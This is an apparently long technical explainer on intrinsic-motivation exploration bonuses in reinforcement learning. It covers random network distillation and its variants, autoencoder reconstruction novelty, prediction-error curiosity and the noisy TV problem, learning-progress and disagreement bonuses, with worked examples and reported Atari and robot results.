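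| Earlier visits to (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 9 | 7.29 | 5.90 | 3.14 | 1.09 | 0.13 |

Like a count bonus, the bonus for (1, 0) falls with each visit to (1, 0) and doesn't change with visits to (0, 1). But the bonus for (0, 1) starts at only 1, so the agent gets a larger bonus for its eleventh visit to (1, 0) than for its first visit to (0, 1).

The bonus also fades quickly, losing 19% per visit. After n visits it is below 16/n, so by Kolter and Ng's result it cannot guarantee enough exploration. Lobel and colleagues point out that in larger networks nobody knows in advance how fast the bonus will fall, because that depends on how training proceeds.

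Suppose the first feature means that the agent is holding a key, and the second that it is standing at a locked door. After enough visits to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the predictor's weights are 3 and 1. For the new state (1, 1), the target gives 4 and the predictor gives 3 + 1 = 4, so the bonus is zero even though the agent has never stood at the door with the key.

Larger networks aren't linear and will rarely predict a new combination exactly, but training on some states still reduces their errors on others. This helps when two frames differ only by a flicker, but hurts when the new combination is the one that opens the door.

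Recent theory relates the bonus to disagreement within a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where the networks disagree, the data does not determine the answer. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that, for infinitely wide networks trained to completion, the expected error in random network distillation matches the variance of such an ensemble, apart from a constant factor. In the linear example, every member of an ensemble trained on (1, 0) and (0, 1) would agree about (1, 1). The agent has nothing left to learn there if the effects of the key and the door simply add up, but if the key opens the door, it still has to learn that interaction, which a linear model cannot represent.

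The theory explains little about how the bonus fades with visits, because a predictor trained to completion makes no error on any state in its data, whether the agent has been there once or a hundred times. The bonus declines gradually in the table only because training is incomplete.

### What it achieved in Atari games

Burda and colleagues tested the method on six Atari games known to be hard to explore. The table compares its final average scores with those of the same learner without a bonus, and with average human scores. Each trained agent's score is an average of three runs.

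| Game | No bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The Montezuma's Revenge result was a record in 2018 for agents without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The previous best average, about 3,700, came from pseudo-counts. In Private Eye, the bonus raised the score greatly, but only to an eighth of the human average. It made no real difference in Solaris, and in Pitfall neither agent found any positive reward.

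The improvement took a great deal of experience. Most of the runs used 1.97 billion frames, or just over a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second, whereas the pseudo-count agents had trained for 100 million. Increasing the number of parallel copies to 1,024 raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge to about 10,000. One smaller but longer run visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and scored 17,500.

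The bonus also worked without any task reward. Agents trained this way consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one run found 21. Four of the five runs in the best setting reached a score of 6,700 at some point, because an agent has to collect keys and open doors to see new rooms, and the game gives points for both. The agents did not keep scoring well, because a familiar key no longer earned much of a bonus.

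These experiments show that the bonus can drive exploration over long sequences of actions, but not that it suits games in general. Lobel and colleagues, citing a later re-test on Atari games, suggest that leading exploration methods had arguably overfitted to Montezuma's Revenge.

### Dancing with skulls and wasting keys

Once an agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably obtain, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. This is the "dancing with skulls" mentioned earlier. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall.

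"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that the agent keeps jumping over the skull because such moments are rare in its experience. This is probably not the whole explanation, because every jump gives the predictor another example and should reduce the bonus. Another reason may be that the agent's return from bonuses includes those earned after "game over", so the agent loses little by dying.

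The other failure concerns planning. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and four keys, each of which can open any door but only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent must save two keys by leaving two of the easier doors shut, which means giving up the immediate task reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus did not outweigh this lost reward, and their agents kept enough keys only occasionally, by luck.

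Discounting makes long-term exploration harder. With γ at 0.99, a bonus 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its value, but raising γ for the bonus made overall results worse. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method can explore the consequences of short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not strategies that require coordinated decisions over a long time.

### Making the bonus behave like a count

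Several later methods fix the unpredictable rate at which the bonus fades. They do this by making the predictor's target random on purpose.

Lobel and colleagues' Coin Flip Network uses random coin flips in place of a target network. At each visit to a state, the program flips a set of coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the results. Because the flips are random, the network can do no better than learn each coin's average for that state. After one visit, the average is either +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n, because positive and negative flips increasingly cancel out. Averaging the network's squared outputs across the coins and taking the square root therefore gives an approximate count bonus of 1/√n.

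The Coin Flip Network clearly beat random network distillation on eight robot-control tasks with rare rewards, and was competitive with it on Montezuma's Revenge. But it does not remove the problem of new combinations. In the linear example, after 100 visits each to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the bonus for (1, 1) would be about √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14, when a state the agent has never visited should get 1. Lobel and colleagues add the output of a frozen random network to raise the bonus for new states, but in a purely linear model, training would cancel this for (1, 1) as well.

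An earlier paper, *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* (2021), also trains models to predict random values, and uses the largest of their predictions as the bonus. In linear problems, this provably approximates a standard bonus with strong guarantees.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses many frozen target networks and picks one at random for each training example. The predictor gradually approaches the average of all the targets, and its distance from that average shows roughly how often it has seen the state. The bonus combines the squared distance, which is more reliable for rarely seen states, with an estimate of 1/√n that becomes more reliable as the number of visits, n, grows.

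Yang and colleagues measured how unequal the bonuses were before training, when every state is equally new and should get the same bonus. On a scale where 0 means equal, inequality was 0.038 with the original method and 0.007 with theirs. After training, the bonuses' mismatch with 1/√n was 0.095 with the original method versus 0.048 with theirs. Their theoretical explanation for the more equal start is weaker than this evidence. In their linear model, adding targets shrinks the expected gap between two states' bonuses and the bonuses themselves in the same proportion, so the ratio between the bonuses doesn't change.

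The bonus can also serve as a penalty. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data cannot test unfamiliar actions, so Yang and colleagues subtract the bonus to discourage them. Their version averaged 76.0 on six sets of maze data, compared with 60.9 for the original method used as the penalty.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs only one frozen target. The target's output for a state is the centre of a bell curve, and each training example uses a random value from that curve. After n visits, a fully trained predictor would have learned the average of n such values. The expected squared distance between that average and the centre is σ²/n, where σ is the curve's standard deviation. If σ is zero, the method becomes ordinary random network distillation. Yang and colleagues' approach becomes the same as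 this one when it has infinitely many targets.

Fang and colleagues compared all three methods with PPO over five runs per task. Some of their results were:

| Task | PPO, no bonus | Original method | Many targets | Random distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 5,494 | 6,829 | 8,238 |
| Gravitar | 99 | 3,130 | 3,875 | 3,342 |
| Breakout | 79 | 54 | 69 | 109 |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 0 | 0 | 122 | 192 |

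Random distribution distillation came first in three of these four tasks. In Breakout, where rewards are frequent, the original bonus left the agent worse off than no bonus. But the scores are hard to compare with earlier ones. The new method scored 8,238 on Montezuma's Revenge, barely more than the 8,152 the original method scored in 2018. The paper's table also gives a standard error of 223 for the new method on this game and exactly zero for all its rivals, so the methods may not have been tested in the same way. The bonus also has a theoretical weakness. Because it is the squared distance, it fades as 1/n once the predictor has caught up, which is too fast for the guarantees that apply to bonuses fading as 1/√n.

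### Changing what the target can distinguish

Improving how fast the bonus fades doesn't help if the target gives nearly the same output for different states that matter. *Self-supervised network distillation* (Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš, 2023) found that in Montezuma's Revenge, a random target separates different rooms well but barely distinguishes states within a room. The predictor soon learns to imitate the target everywhere, and the bonus disappears.

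They therefore train the target too, in three ways. One makes the target's outputs differ more between different frames and less between altered copies of the same frame. The other two rely on consecutive frames usually showing nearly the same situation. The predictor then has a harder task, and small changes in a room produce larger errors. In a test on recorded frames, the original bonus faded towards zero even for later frames that the predictor had not seen, while bonuses based on trained targets stayed high.

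Pecháč and colleagues trained agents on ten games, giving a reward of 1 each time the score rose. In Montezuma's Revenge, the average reward per episode was 5.3 with a random target and 8.9 with the best trained target. In the platform game CoinRun, the corresponding averages were 0.25 and 9.4. In Solaris, agents earned 8.1 without a bonus, 3.8 with random network distillation, and 11.6 with the best trained target. No agent earned anything in Pitfall, perhaps because its many moving creatures kept the bonus high in rooms the agent had already explored.

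None of the three ways of training the target was best in every game, and in Gravitar two of them did worse than a random target. In one variant, the target's outputs grew out of control until the researchers added a penalty. The researchers had tuned their settings on Montezuma's Revenge, which may have improved their methods' results in that game.

DEVOTE, the algorithm in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), instead lets the designer choose how far knowledge of one state should extend to others. It replaces the random target network with a set of random functions made of cosine waves. The designer sets a length scale, which controls how quickly these functions vary. A second network learns to cancel the functions in states the agent has visited, and what remains is the novelty signal.

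A short length scale can solve the problem of the key and the door, because the agent would still have a reason to try the new combination. For ideal functions of this kind, learning the exact values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves 96% of the original variance at (1, 1) if the length scale is 0.5, but only 2% if it is 5. If the length scale is too short, however, trivial differences also count as new.

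DEVOTE also uses a separate value network to estimate how much novelty the agent can reach from each state. It periodically moves this network and the exploring policy partway back towards random weights, because networks that follow a constantly changing bonus can gradually lose their ability to learn. In a U-shaped maze, agents without these partial resets eventually stopped making progress.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared the methods in three environments without a task reward, with five runs each. Random network distillation explored more than a learner without a bonus in the boat-and-chest grid and with a simulated running cheetah, but failed in a spiral maze. DEVOTE matched the best method in the grid and beat all the others with the cheetah and in the maze. Almost any random target works for the grid's one-hot description, as in the linear example.

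DEVOTE has so far worked with measurements such as positions and velocities, where nearby values usually mean similar situations. Pixel differences are a less reliable guide to similarity, because a key appearing in one corner of the screen changes only a few pixels, while a flickering background may change thousands.

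## Autoencoder reconstruction loss as a measure of novelty

Random network distillation trains a network to predict the outputs of a fixed random network. A more direct option is to train an autoencoder to reproduce the image the agent sees, and to treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is new.

An autoencoder is a network that copies its input through a bottleneck. Its encoder, e, turns a picture x into a short list of numbers called the code, and its decoder, d, turns the code back into a picture. The code is too short to hold every pixel, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training pictures, such as where the walls usually are. Training minimises the squared error between the picture and the copy:

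L(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

*Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (2018) uses the same error as a novelty score, because a network that has never trained on anything like x will probably copy it badly. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) demonstrates this with an autoencoder trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. When it copied 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe, the shoe had the largest error.

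To make an exploration bonus, the program trains the autoencoder on the states the agent visits and rewards the agent with the reconstruction loss L(x) for each new observation x. The bonus for a place should shrink as the autoencoder trains on more observations of it. In a baseline from *Learning to See through Action* (2026), this bonus is the robot's only reward. The baseline's loss combines pixel differences with a "perceptual" term, which typically compares features from an image-recognition network.

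### Squared error and structural similarity

Some recent robot-learning systems measure the error differently. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small patches of two pictures by their brightness, their contrast and how closely their patterns match. Identical pictures score 1, so the bonus is

i = 1 − SSIM(x, d(e(x)))

Suppose a patch alternates between brightness 0.4 and 0.6. One copy has the right pattern, but every pixel is 0.1 too bright. Another copy is a uniform 0.5. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, but with the usual constants the bonus is 0.02 for the first copy and 0.92 for the second. The bonus is therefore much more sensitive to a lost pattern than to a change in lighting.

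In *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli*, Valencia, Williams and colleagues (2024) base the novelty bonus on structural similarity (SSIM) because they consider it more consistent than squared error. However, they still train the autoencoder on squared error. A faint texture contributes almost nothing to squared error, so the autoencoder gets little training to reconstruct it, but leaving it out can lower SSIM a lot. The bonus for a faintly textured wall could therefore stay high after many visits.

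Their system compresses three consecutive colour frames from 63,504 numbers to a code of 200, which the policy also uses as its input. The agent's bonus is the reconstruction term plus a surprise term, which is the error in predicting the next code. In six simulated tasks, with five runs each, the bonuses helped most on tasks that were hard or had rare rewards. They made little difference to walking or spinning an object. The researchers also trained a real two-fingered gripper to turn a valve to a target angle, using only webcam images and about 11 hours of practice. Without the bonuses, the same learner struggled when the valve started each attempt at a random angle. The researchers always used the two bonuses together, so these results don't show how much reconstruction contributed.

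Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026) tested novelty and surprise separately in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*. Many agents store past steps and train on samples from this store, and the paper also used both signals to choose these samples. The chance of sampling a step is proportional to its combined novelty and surprise, raised to the power 0.7, so a step with a score of 0.4 is sampled 2.6 times as often as one with a score of 0.1. This use of novelty doesn't change the reward, so it gives the agent no extra incentive to seek novelty.

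In five simulated tasks, using both novelty and surprise for sampling and as a reward gave the best results overall. Novelty alone guided sampling better than surprise alone in most tasks. In the running-cheetah task, adding surprise to the reward made the agent perform worse. The rival methods did not always reach their previously published scores, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Compressing a state is a different job

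An autoencoder can also support a bonus that doesn't depend on its reconstruction loss. In *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015) used one only to compress Atari frames into codes. A second network predicted the next code from the current code and the action, and the bonus came from the error in that prediction.

A bonus based on next-frame prediction error measures surprise, so it can be high when reconstruction error is low. In a familiar room where a door opens at random, the autoencoder reconstructs every frame well, but the next frame is hard to predict.

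Stadie and colleagues compressed the frames because predicting raw pixels gave nearly equal bonuses at most steps. Compression didn't always fix this. In Q\*bert, the background changes colour after the first level, and the bonuses again became nearly equal almost everywhere. The better of their two versions scored 3,291, compared with 4,649 for the same learner without a bonus.

### Where reconstruction misleads

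An autoencoder may accurately reconstruct things it was never trained on. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) warns that the assumption behind using autoencoders to detect faults or fraud, that anomalies are harder to reconstruct, can fail even when the training data contain no anomalies.

The key and the locked door from the linear example illustrate this. Each state has three features: holding the key, standing at the door, and standing in water. Suppose a linear autoencoder has a code of two numbers and has trained fully on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). It copies the first two features exactly and drops the third. It therefore reconstructs standing in water, (0, 0, 1), as (0, 0, 0), which earns a bonus of 1. But it reconstructs the untried combination of key and door, (1, 1, 0), perfectly, so that state earns no bonus, as with random network distillation.

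Widening the code makes this worse, because with three numbers the network could copy every possible state and the bonus would vanish. A narrower code, however, leaves errors on familiar states. Valencia and colleagues chose 200 numbers after trying several sizes on one task, and that size may not suit another.

Errors on familiar states are a problem because they differ from state to state. A cluttered workshop is harder to reconstruct than a bare corridor, so it may produce a larger bonus on the thousandth visit than a new corridor does on the first. *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021) notes that reconstruction error alone works poorly with noise, changing backgrounds and changing viewing angles, all of which are common for a moving robot. In the extreme case of pure static, where 7,056 pixels vary independently, a linear autoencoder with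 a code of 200 numbers can capture at most 2.8% of the variation, so at least 97% remains as error however long it trains.

Small objects have the opposite problem. An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, and a key that measures 2 by 2 covers four of them. If the key is white on a black floor and the copy leaves it out entirely, the mean squared error rises by only 0.0006. Getting every pixel wrong by 0.024, a barely visible difference, has the same effect. Training minimises this same average, so it also does little to make the network represent the key. SSIM helps somewhat because the missing key lowers the score of every patch that overlaps it, but when patches are 11 pixels wide, only 2–3% of them do.

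### Reconstruction or a random target?

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) compared the two bonuses in three MiniGrid mazes. The agents received short descriptions of what was in view instead of pictures. The table gives the average return over five runs after 10 million steps, multiplied by 100.

| Task | No bonus | Random target | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 0.0 | 48.3 | 1.4 |
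| Avoid moving obstacles | −27.0 | −13.6 | −5.1 |
| Cross a field of lava | 78.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |

The autoencoder failed almost completely in the key task. Le and colleagues think this is because the agent's view is nearly empty most of the time, so the error hardly changes when the agent picks up the key. The autoencoder's small advantage over the random target in the lava task isn't meaningful, since the random target's results there had a standard deviation of 35. Both bonuses did much worse than no bonus in that task, apparently because states near lava are hard to predict and so drew the agents towards them.

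*Adventurer* (Liu and Liu, 2025) compared a random target with a variational autoencoder, a relative of the autoencoder that adds randomness to the code. The random target did better in Montezuma's Revenge and Gravitar. The variational autoencoder's error was large for old and new states alike, and its results varied more during training. A plain autoencoder might have done better. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) tested both kinds on simulated robots, and the plain one was better at telling demonstrated behaviour from other behaviour.

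The main reasons to use reconstruction loss are practical. If a robot that learns from images already needs an autoencoder to compress them, the bonus adds little to the system. A designer can also look at the reconstructed images to see what the network is missing, which is impossible with the meaningless numbers a random target network produces. Pecháč and colleagues point out that a random target also needs suitable starting weights.

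Reconstruction loss is a reasonable choice when the camera is steady, the scenes are about equally detailed, and new situations change much of the image. A random target is the safer first choice when success depends on a small object or when some places are far more cluttered than others, though it can also miss small changes within a room.

### Reconstructing something more useful

Liu and Liu tried to improve the error measure. Their method trains a generator, which makes pictures from codes, against a discriminator, which learns to tell real pairs of pictures and codes from generated ones. An encoder learns to turn pictures into codes, so the system can copy a picture as an autoencoder does. The novelty score is

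B = 0.9 × pixel error + 0.1 × feature error

The feature error is the difference between the discriminator's internal responses to the original and to the copy. Pixel error separates new rooms from old ones well but exaggerates the novelty of an unseen frame from a familiar room. Feature error is low for such a frame, but it separates new rooms from old ones less clearly.

The combined score beat random network distillation by more than 20% in Montezuma's Revenge and Gravitar, over six runs, and did better at turning a block with a simulated hand. The two methods were about equal in Solaris and at picking up an object with a simulated arm. Liu and Liu also report that their score was the best at separating frames from two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. They had chosen the weight of 0.9 using that same test, so the game scores are better evidence.

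Another remedy is to reconstruct only the object that matters. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to mark the pixels that show, say, a microwave door handle. The policy's network learns to reproduce this mask from the robot's wrist camera image. The bonus is the network's error, capped at 1 and scaled. Background clutter then adds to the error only if it affects where the network places the object.

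Success averaged 88% across five simulated tasks with this bonus and 44% without it. The exception was opening a cabinet, an easy task in which success fell from 99% to 90%. A random-target bonus often did not help, and in several cases it lowered performance. A real robot arm, trained only in simulation, lifted an object in eight of ten attempts.

Mao and colleagues also tried rewarding the number of object pixels in view. This reward worked well in the kitchen tasks but led to only 48% success at lifting an object, compared with 95% for the reconstruction bonus. In a related baseline, the agent learned to make the object look large instead of doing anything useful with it.

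Their explanation that the reconstruction bonus directs exploration towards the object may not cover every task. On a knob-turning task, the vision-language model's masks hardly overlapped the true ones, with an average score of 0.007 out of 1, but the method still outperformed the alternatives tested.

Le and colleagues train an autoencoder on the agent's surprises and reward the agent for those that the autoencoder cannot reproduce, which they call surprise novelty. The autoencoder trains on each error as a full list of numbers, which preserves its pattern, whereas surprise is usually reduced to one number, the size of the error.

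Suppose past errors have all followed the pattern (3, 4), which has length 5, and a linear autoencoder with a one-number code has learned it. Another (3, 4) now earns no bonus, and neither does (6, 8), although it is twice as large. An error of (5, 0) also has length 5, but its closest reconstruction is (1.8, 2.4), so it earns a bonus of 4, the distance between the two. A second memory holds up to 128 surprises from the current episode and gives the autoencoder a blend of similar ones as extra input. Without this memory, a surprise repeated within an episode would earn the same bonus again, because the autoencoder doesn't train between the two events.

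In the key task, adding this memory to the autoencoder bonus raised the return from 1.4 to 91.2, the best result of any method tested. Picking up the key barely changed the size of the autoencoder's error but changed its pattern. When the surprises came from a random target instead, the memory raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge from 2,475 to 5,187 after 50 million frames.

The method is less convincing as a solution to the noisy TV problem. In a maze where the agent could switch on a screen of static at any time, the memory raised random network distillation's return by about 25%, to 0.9, but an agent with no bonus reached 0.85. The static still earned the highest bonus of all the sights the researchers compared. They suggest that the autoencoder learns to copy random surprises to its output. But its middle layer has only 32 units for an input of 1,024 numbers, so this can work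 only if the surprises follow a few common patterns.

### Rewarding familiar states instead

Malomgré and Simoens reverse the novelty bonus by rewarding the agent when reconstruction error is low. They train several autoencoders on states from an expert's demonstrations, so a low error means that the agent's state resembles the expert's. The demonstrations can be incomplete, since the method needs no record of the expert's actions and, in the main tests, used only every fifth state. Another network weights each autoencoder's reconstruction, and the weighted reconstructions are added to give a single one with error L.

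The reward is highest, at κ, when L is below a lower threshold, and zero when L is above an upper one. In between it is

κ · exp(−s (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min))

where s sets how steeply it falls. For a simulated two-legged walker, the settings were κ = 2, s = 100, and thresholds of 0.04 and 0.5. An error of 0.04 earns 2, but an error of 0.05 earns only 0.23.

With good demonstrations and the guidance reward, a simulated four-legged "ant" achieved an average task return of 5,282, compared with 3,604 from the task reward alone. Part of the gain probably came from letting the agent practise from the expert's states before the main training, because agents that had this practice but no guidance reward reached 4,816. For the running cheetah, guidance lowered the return from 11,217 to 9,867. The autoencoders recognised expert-like states mainly near the start, which encouraged the agent to stay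 there.

This proxy reward can also be high when the agent does badly at the task. In a test where the ant received only the guidance reward, a strict threshold gave a guidance return of 920 and a task return of 4,139. The lower threshold, so loose that many ordinary states counted as expert-like, gave almost the same guidance return, 917, but a task return of −1,813.

Malomgré and Simoens also tested ordinary exploration bonuses in an environment with frequent task rewards. They found that bonuses based on a random target, next-state prediction error and autoencoder error can all slow learning there, even though they had set the first two to only about 1% of the task reward. They retested two of the bonuses with the ant earning a reward only at distant checkpoints, and neither helped. The ant averaged 4 with the task reward alone, about zero with either bonus, and 527 with guidance from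 the demonstrations.

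## Rewarding prediction error, and the noisy TV problem

Reconstruction loss depends on a single picture. Curiosity, in the sense Jürgen Schmidhuber gave it in 1991, depends on what happens next. The agent trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and its own action, and earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the original reward as the distance between prediction and outcome:

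i = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖

Here f is the model, s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Suppose a robot pushes a cup for the first time, and its model predicts that the cup will slide 10 centimetres. If the cup slides only 4, the reward is 6. With practice the predictions improve and the reward for pushing the cup shrinks, so the robot gets more reward by trying something else.

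### Choosing what to predict

A camera image has thousands of pixels, and many of the changes in it, such as moving shadows, have nothing to do with what the agent did. The intrinsic curiosity module, which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), therefore predicts a shorter description of the next state. An encoder turns each state s into a list of features, φ(s). An inverse model receives the features of two consecutive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training for this guess favours features that reveal the agent's own action. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. Apart from a constant factor, the reward is its squared error:

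i = ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

If the agent turns left while leaves blow outside a window, the turn can be inferred from the shift in the walls but not from the leaves, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent the leaves. Training also does little to make it represent a door that closes on a timer, even if the agent needs to get through it.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments, with no signal that an episode had ended. Predicting raw pixels worked badly. Agents that predicted features from an inverse model outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those that predicted features from a frozen random network did so in 70%. The inverse model's learned features may transfer better. Agents that had practised on one level of Super Mario Bros. did well on a similar second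 level with either kind of feature, but only the learned features helped on a level with a different colour scheme.

Some of the agents played well. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the remaining bricks form less and less familiar patterns, while losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore tries to stay alive, and scores points as a side effect. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator. The researchers suggest that game designers lead players towards new things, so seeking novelty often raises the score. In games where it doesn't, a curious agent can do worse than one that plays at random.

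### A television in the maze

The reward fades only if the model can learn to predict what happens. Burda and colleagues point out that even for a perfect model, the expected surprise equals the entropy of the outcome, so the most random events give the largest rewards. A fair coin gives an average reward of one bit per toss, while a television that jumps to one of 32 channels at random gives five bits per jump.

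They tested this in a 3D maze of nine rooms, with a reward only at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Features from the inverse model did not solve the problem. If pressing a button changes the channel, the new picture helps the inverse model infer that the agent pressed it, so training encourages the encoder to represent the screen. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) argues more generally that the module moves unpredictability into the learned features without removing it.

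The large-scale study found no such trap in its ordinary games. Two months later, in their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues reported one in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of its new one, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence. An agent rewarded for next-state prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary.

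The boundary between rooms attracts the agent because prediction error there stays large. Suppose a step takes the agent into the next room three times in four and otherwise leaves it where it is. If the features of the two views are a distance D apart, the best prediction lies three quarters of the way from the current view's features to the next room's. Its expected squared error is 3/16 × D², which training cannot lower. D is small in the middle of a room, where a repeated action moves the character by a few pixels, but large at the boundary, where the whole screen changes.

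This agent averaged 400 points, about a twentieth of the score with random network distillation and less than a sixth of that with no bonus. The researchers changed only what the predictor had to predict, so the result is good evidence against this form of curiosity in games with random outcomes. They saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall.

### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber also proposed, in 1991, to reward improvement in the model. In the simplest version, the program measures the error on a transition, trains the model on that transition, and measures the error again:

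i = e(before) − e(after)

This requires one extra prediction per step, and the model must train before the agent gets its reward. Noise can still produce a reward, although the method is meant to give none for outcomes that no model can get better at predicting. This happens because both errors concern the same outcome, and a model can always move its prediction towards an outcome it has just seen. Suppose a coin lands on 0 or 1, the model predicts 0.5, and each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way to the result. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the reward is 0.05, although the next toss is no easier to predict. In this simple example, the reward is always a tenth of the raw error, so the noisy TV is as attractive as before. Bhaskara and Wang expect noise to produce less reward than learnable events on average, but they also consider a single before-and-after comparison too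 erratic.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace the first error with an expected value. In their method, learning progress monitoring, a second network g estimates how large the model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

i = g(o, a) − log(error)

where o is the current observation, the error is the updated model's mean squared error, and g is an estimate on the same logarithmic scale. If g corresponds to an earlier error of 0.04 and the error is now 0.02, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. For static, the new error is about as large as g expects, so the reward averages roughly zero. One drawback of the logarithm is that an improvement from 0.0004 to 0.0002 also earns 0.69, which could keep an agent perfecting predictions that are already good enough.

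Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. This lower bound doesn't establish that a larger reward means a larger information gain, although they call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain. The proof also assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere, which isn't true in a maze with one noisy television.

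The experiments are more persuasive. In a test with handwritten digits, a 0 always led to the same 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. Another test used three versions of a 3D maze: one without noise, one with a wall of static, and one that showed random photographs when the agent stood idle. Averaged across the three, agents trained on learning progress visited 1,348 of 2,176 places, 95 more than the runner-up. In the maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states did slightly better.

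### Disagreement and information gain

Another remedy is to train an ensemble of models and reward the agent where their predictions differ:

i = variance of f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), …, fₘ(s, a)

Suppose five models predict the coin toss as 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, so the variance of their predictions is 0.04. After many tosses, all five predict about 0.5 and the variance is close to zero, although each model is still wrong by about 0.5 on each toss. Measuring disagreement requires training and running several models instead of one. Disagreement can also vanish too early, as it does for the linear models that agree about the untried combination of key and door.

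Hou and colleagues compared these methods in a version of MountainCar, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra action that freezes the car and replaces the position and speed the agent observes with random numbers. The table gives the share of the possible combinations of position and speed that agents reached, averaged over five runs.

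| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Error in inverse-model features | 91% | 13% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Disagreement among models | 91% | 61% |
| Learning progress monitoring | 77% | 67% |

The inverse-model features did very well until the agent got its own source of noise. Agents rewarded for disagreement explored more than those rewarded for learning progress when there was no noise, and a little less when there was, though the second difference is small given how much the runs varied.

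Ensemble methods are immune to noise once every model has learned the average outcome. Before that, random results can make the models' predictions differ, and an agent with limited training time may spend much of it in this early phase. This may explain why disagreement lost a third of its coverage, even though Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, call ensemble methods immune to noise by construction.

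Disagreement is a practical substitute for information gain. If θ stands for the unknown parameters of the environment, Caron and colleagues define information gain as

IG = H(θ before seeing s′) − H(θ after seeing s′)

where H is entropy. For a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the first toss provides an expected 0.28 bits about the bias. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the next toss provides about 0.007 bits. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this kind fade to zero as the agent becomes certain about the environment. Exact calculation is impractical for large neural networks, so they test approximations, including ensembles and Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

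Both measures can reward the same discovery twice. An agent that plans a route past one uncertain junction five times expects to collect the disagreement there five times, although the first visit might settle the matter. Conditional information gain, the method of Joseph and colleagues, subtracts the part that earlier steps of the plan already cover:

i = log(K + σ² − R)

K is the disagreement at this step, σ² an estimate of the noise, and R the overlap with earlier steps. Suppose every step has a disagreement of 1 and σ² is 0.1. If the second step concerns something unrelated to the first, R is zero and the reward is log 1.1, or about 0.10. If both steps concern exactly the same uncertainty, R is 1/1.1 and the reward drops to −1.66.

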